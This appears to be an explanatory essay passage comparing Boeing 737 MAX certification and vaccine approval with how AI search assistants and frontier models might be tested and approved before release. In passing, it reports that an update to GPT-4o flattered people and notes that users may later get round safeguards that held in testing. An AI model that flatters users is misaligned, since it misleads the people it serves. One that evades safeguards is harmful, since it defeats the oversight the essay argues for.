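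In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on its existing 737, and that a new small aircraft was probably the right answer. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated it would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Because Boeing had said what it expected to do before the pressure arrived, this is clearer evidence of a forced change of plan than most of what is known about AI companies.

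The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two such sensors.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the old 737 and the new one. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator,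 to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

A faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes had other causes too. The Indonesian investigators' final report, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, noted that the Lion Air crew had no warning that the plane's two sensors disagreed. A repair shop had also miscalibrated the faulty sensor, and the previous crew had not recorded how it regained control. But without MCAS, a bad sensor could not have pushed the nose down.

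Competition with Airbus may not have been the only pressure on Boeing. The company spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded a second sensor input and more training.

### Who examined the aircraft

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. It has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, because it has limited staff and the company's engineers know the aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees did not always tell the FAA what they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

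Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and 39% of those who answered had perceived "undue pressure". FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

Boeing and Airbus both had to pass certification, so neither could win orders by selling an uncertified aircraft. Boeing's hurry instead affected decisions the rules partly left to the company, such as how to describe a new system and which results to report. A common standard can remove a company's temptation to release a product without approval, but the company may still try to make approval easier to get.

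By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than twice the roughly $7 billion it had saved by not developing a new aircraft. The prospect of such losses did not make Boeing careful enough, probably because its managers thought a crash unlikely. Liability restrains a company only if the company recognizes the danger, which is a reason to have someone outside the company examine a product before its release.

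### Which conditions exist for AI

The vaccine rule had a measurable test of safety, an independent examiner and a regulator that could refuse approval. The table compares this with the 737 MAX and with AI under American and European law.

| Condition | Covid-19 vaccines | Boeing 737 MAX | AI search products | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable test | Yes, with published numbers | Partly, but the FAA did not see a key result | Feasible, but none agreed | For some dangers, with no agreed pass mark |
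| Independent examiner | FDA and outside advisers | Partly Boeing's own employees | None required | Some, mostly at the company's invitation |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, but the FAA lacked important facts | No | Not before release |

For search, lawmakers could supply all three. A hypothetical standard might require fewer than one wrong dose per 100,000 answers about medicines. If an assistant answered about 300,000 randomly chosen questions without a wrong dose, an examiner could be 95% confident that it met the standard. Software could check most of the answers against a reference book. The examiner would have to keep the questions secret so that companies couldn't train their assistants on them. A regulator would also need the authority to block the release of an assistant that failed.

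Frontier models are harder to assess than vaccines or aircraft, because there is no agreed limit on how much help with a weapon is too much, and a determined user may later find a way round safeguards that held in the test. Under the companies' own safety rules, their staff or managers usually make the final judgement. This is weaker than the arrangement at Boeing, where the employees at least formally represented the regulator.

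Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would improve on this, but access may not be enough. Several of the Boeing employees kept safety information from the FAA because no rule required them to share it. An evaluator at an AI company would need a duty to report serious findings to someone who could stop the release.

### Where the comparison fails

A vaccine stays much the same after approval, while a company may change a chatbot every few weeks. The version of GPT-4o that flattered people was an update to a model already on sale. If every update needed two months of observation and the company tested one at a time, it could release only six a year. Aviation regulators instead ask whether a change is significant, but Boeing's description of MCAS shows how a company can make a change look smaller than it is. OpenAI's rules carry a similar risk because the company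 decides which updates are minor. Running the same automated tests on every version would avoid disputes over whether a change is significant.

Vaccine trials also measure harm directly, by counting infections and side effects. Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers use a model to build a real weapon, so researchers have to test parts of the task with harmless substitutes and guess how well the results apply to real weapons.

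Even a good trial misses rare harms. In April 2021, US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. Doctors could connect the illness with the vaccine, and the pause prevented further cases while regulators investigated. Regulators also grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash to prevent further crashes while they investigated. But investigators might never trace a pathogen to the AI model that helped someone make it, and withdrawing the model would come too late to prevent the harm. Approval of AI models would therefore have to catch more of the danger before release than vaccine approval does, using a less reliable test.

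But delay does much less harm in search than it did with the vaccine. Covid-19 was killing about 1,000 Americans a day when Pfizer announced its result, and the FDA took until 11 December to authorize the vaccine. Supplies were small at first, so authorizing it sooner would have saved fewer than 1,000 lives a day, but some people probably died because of the wait. If a search assistant arrives a month late, its users mostly lose some convenience, since they can keep using the ordinary page of links.
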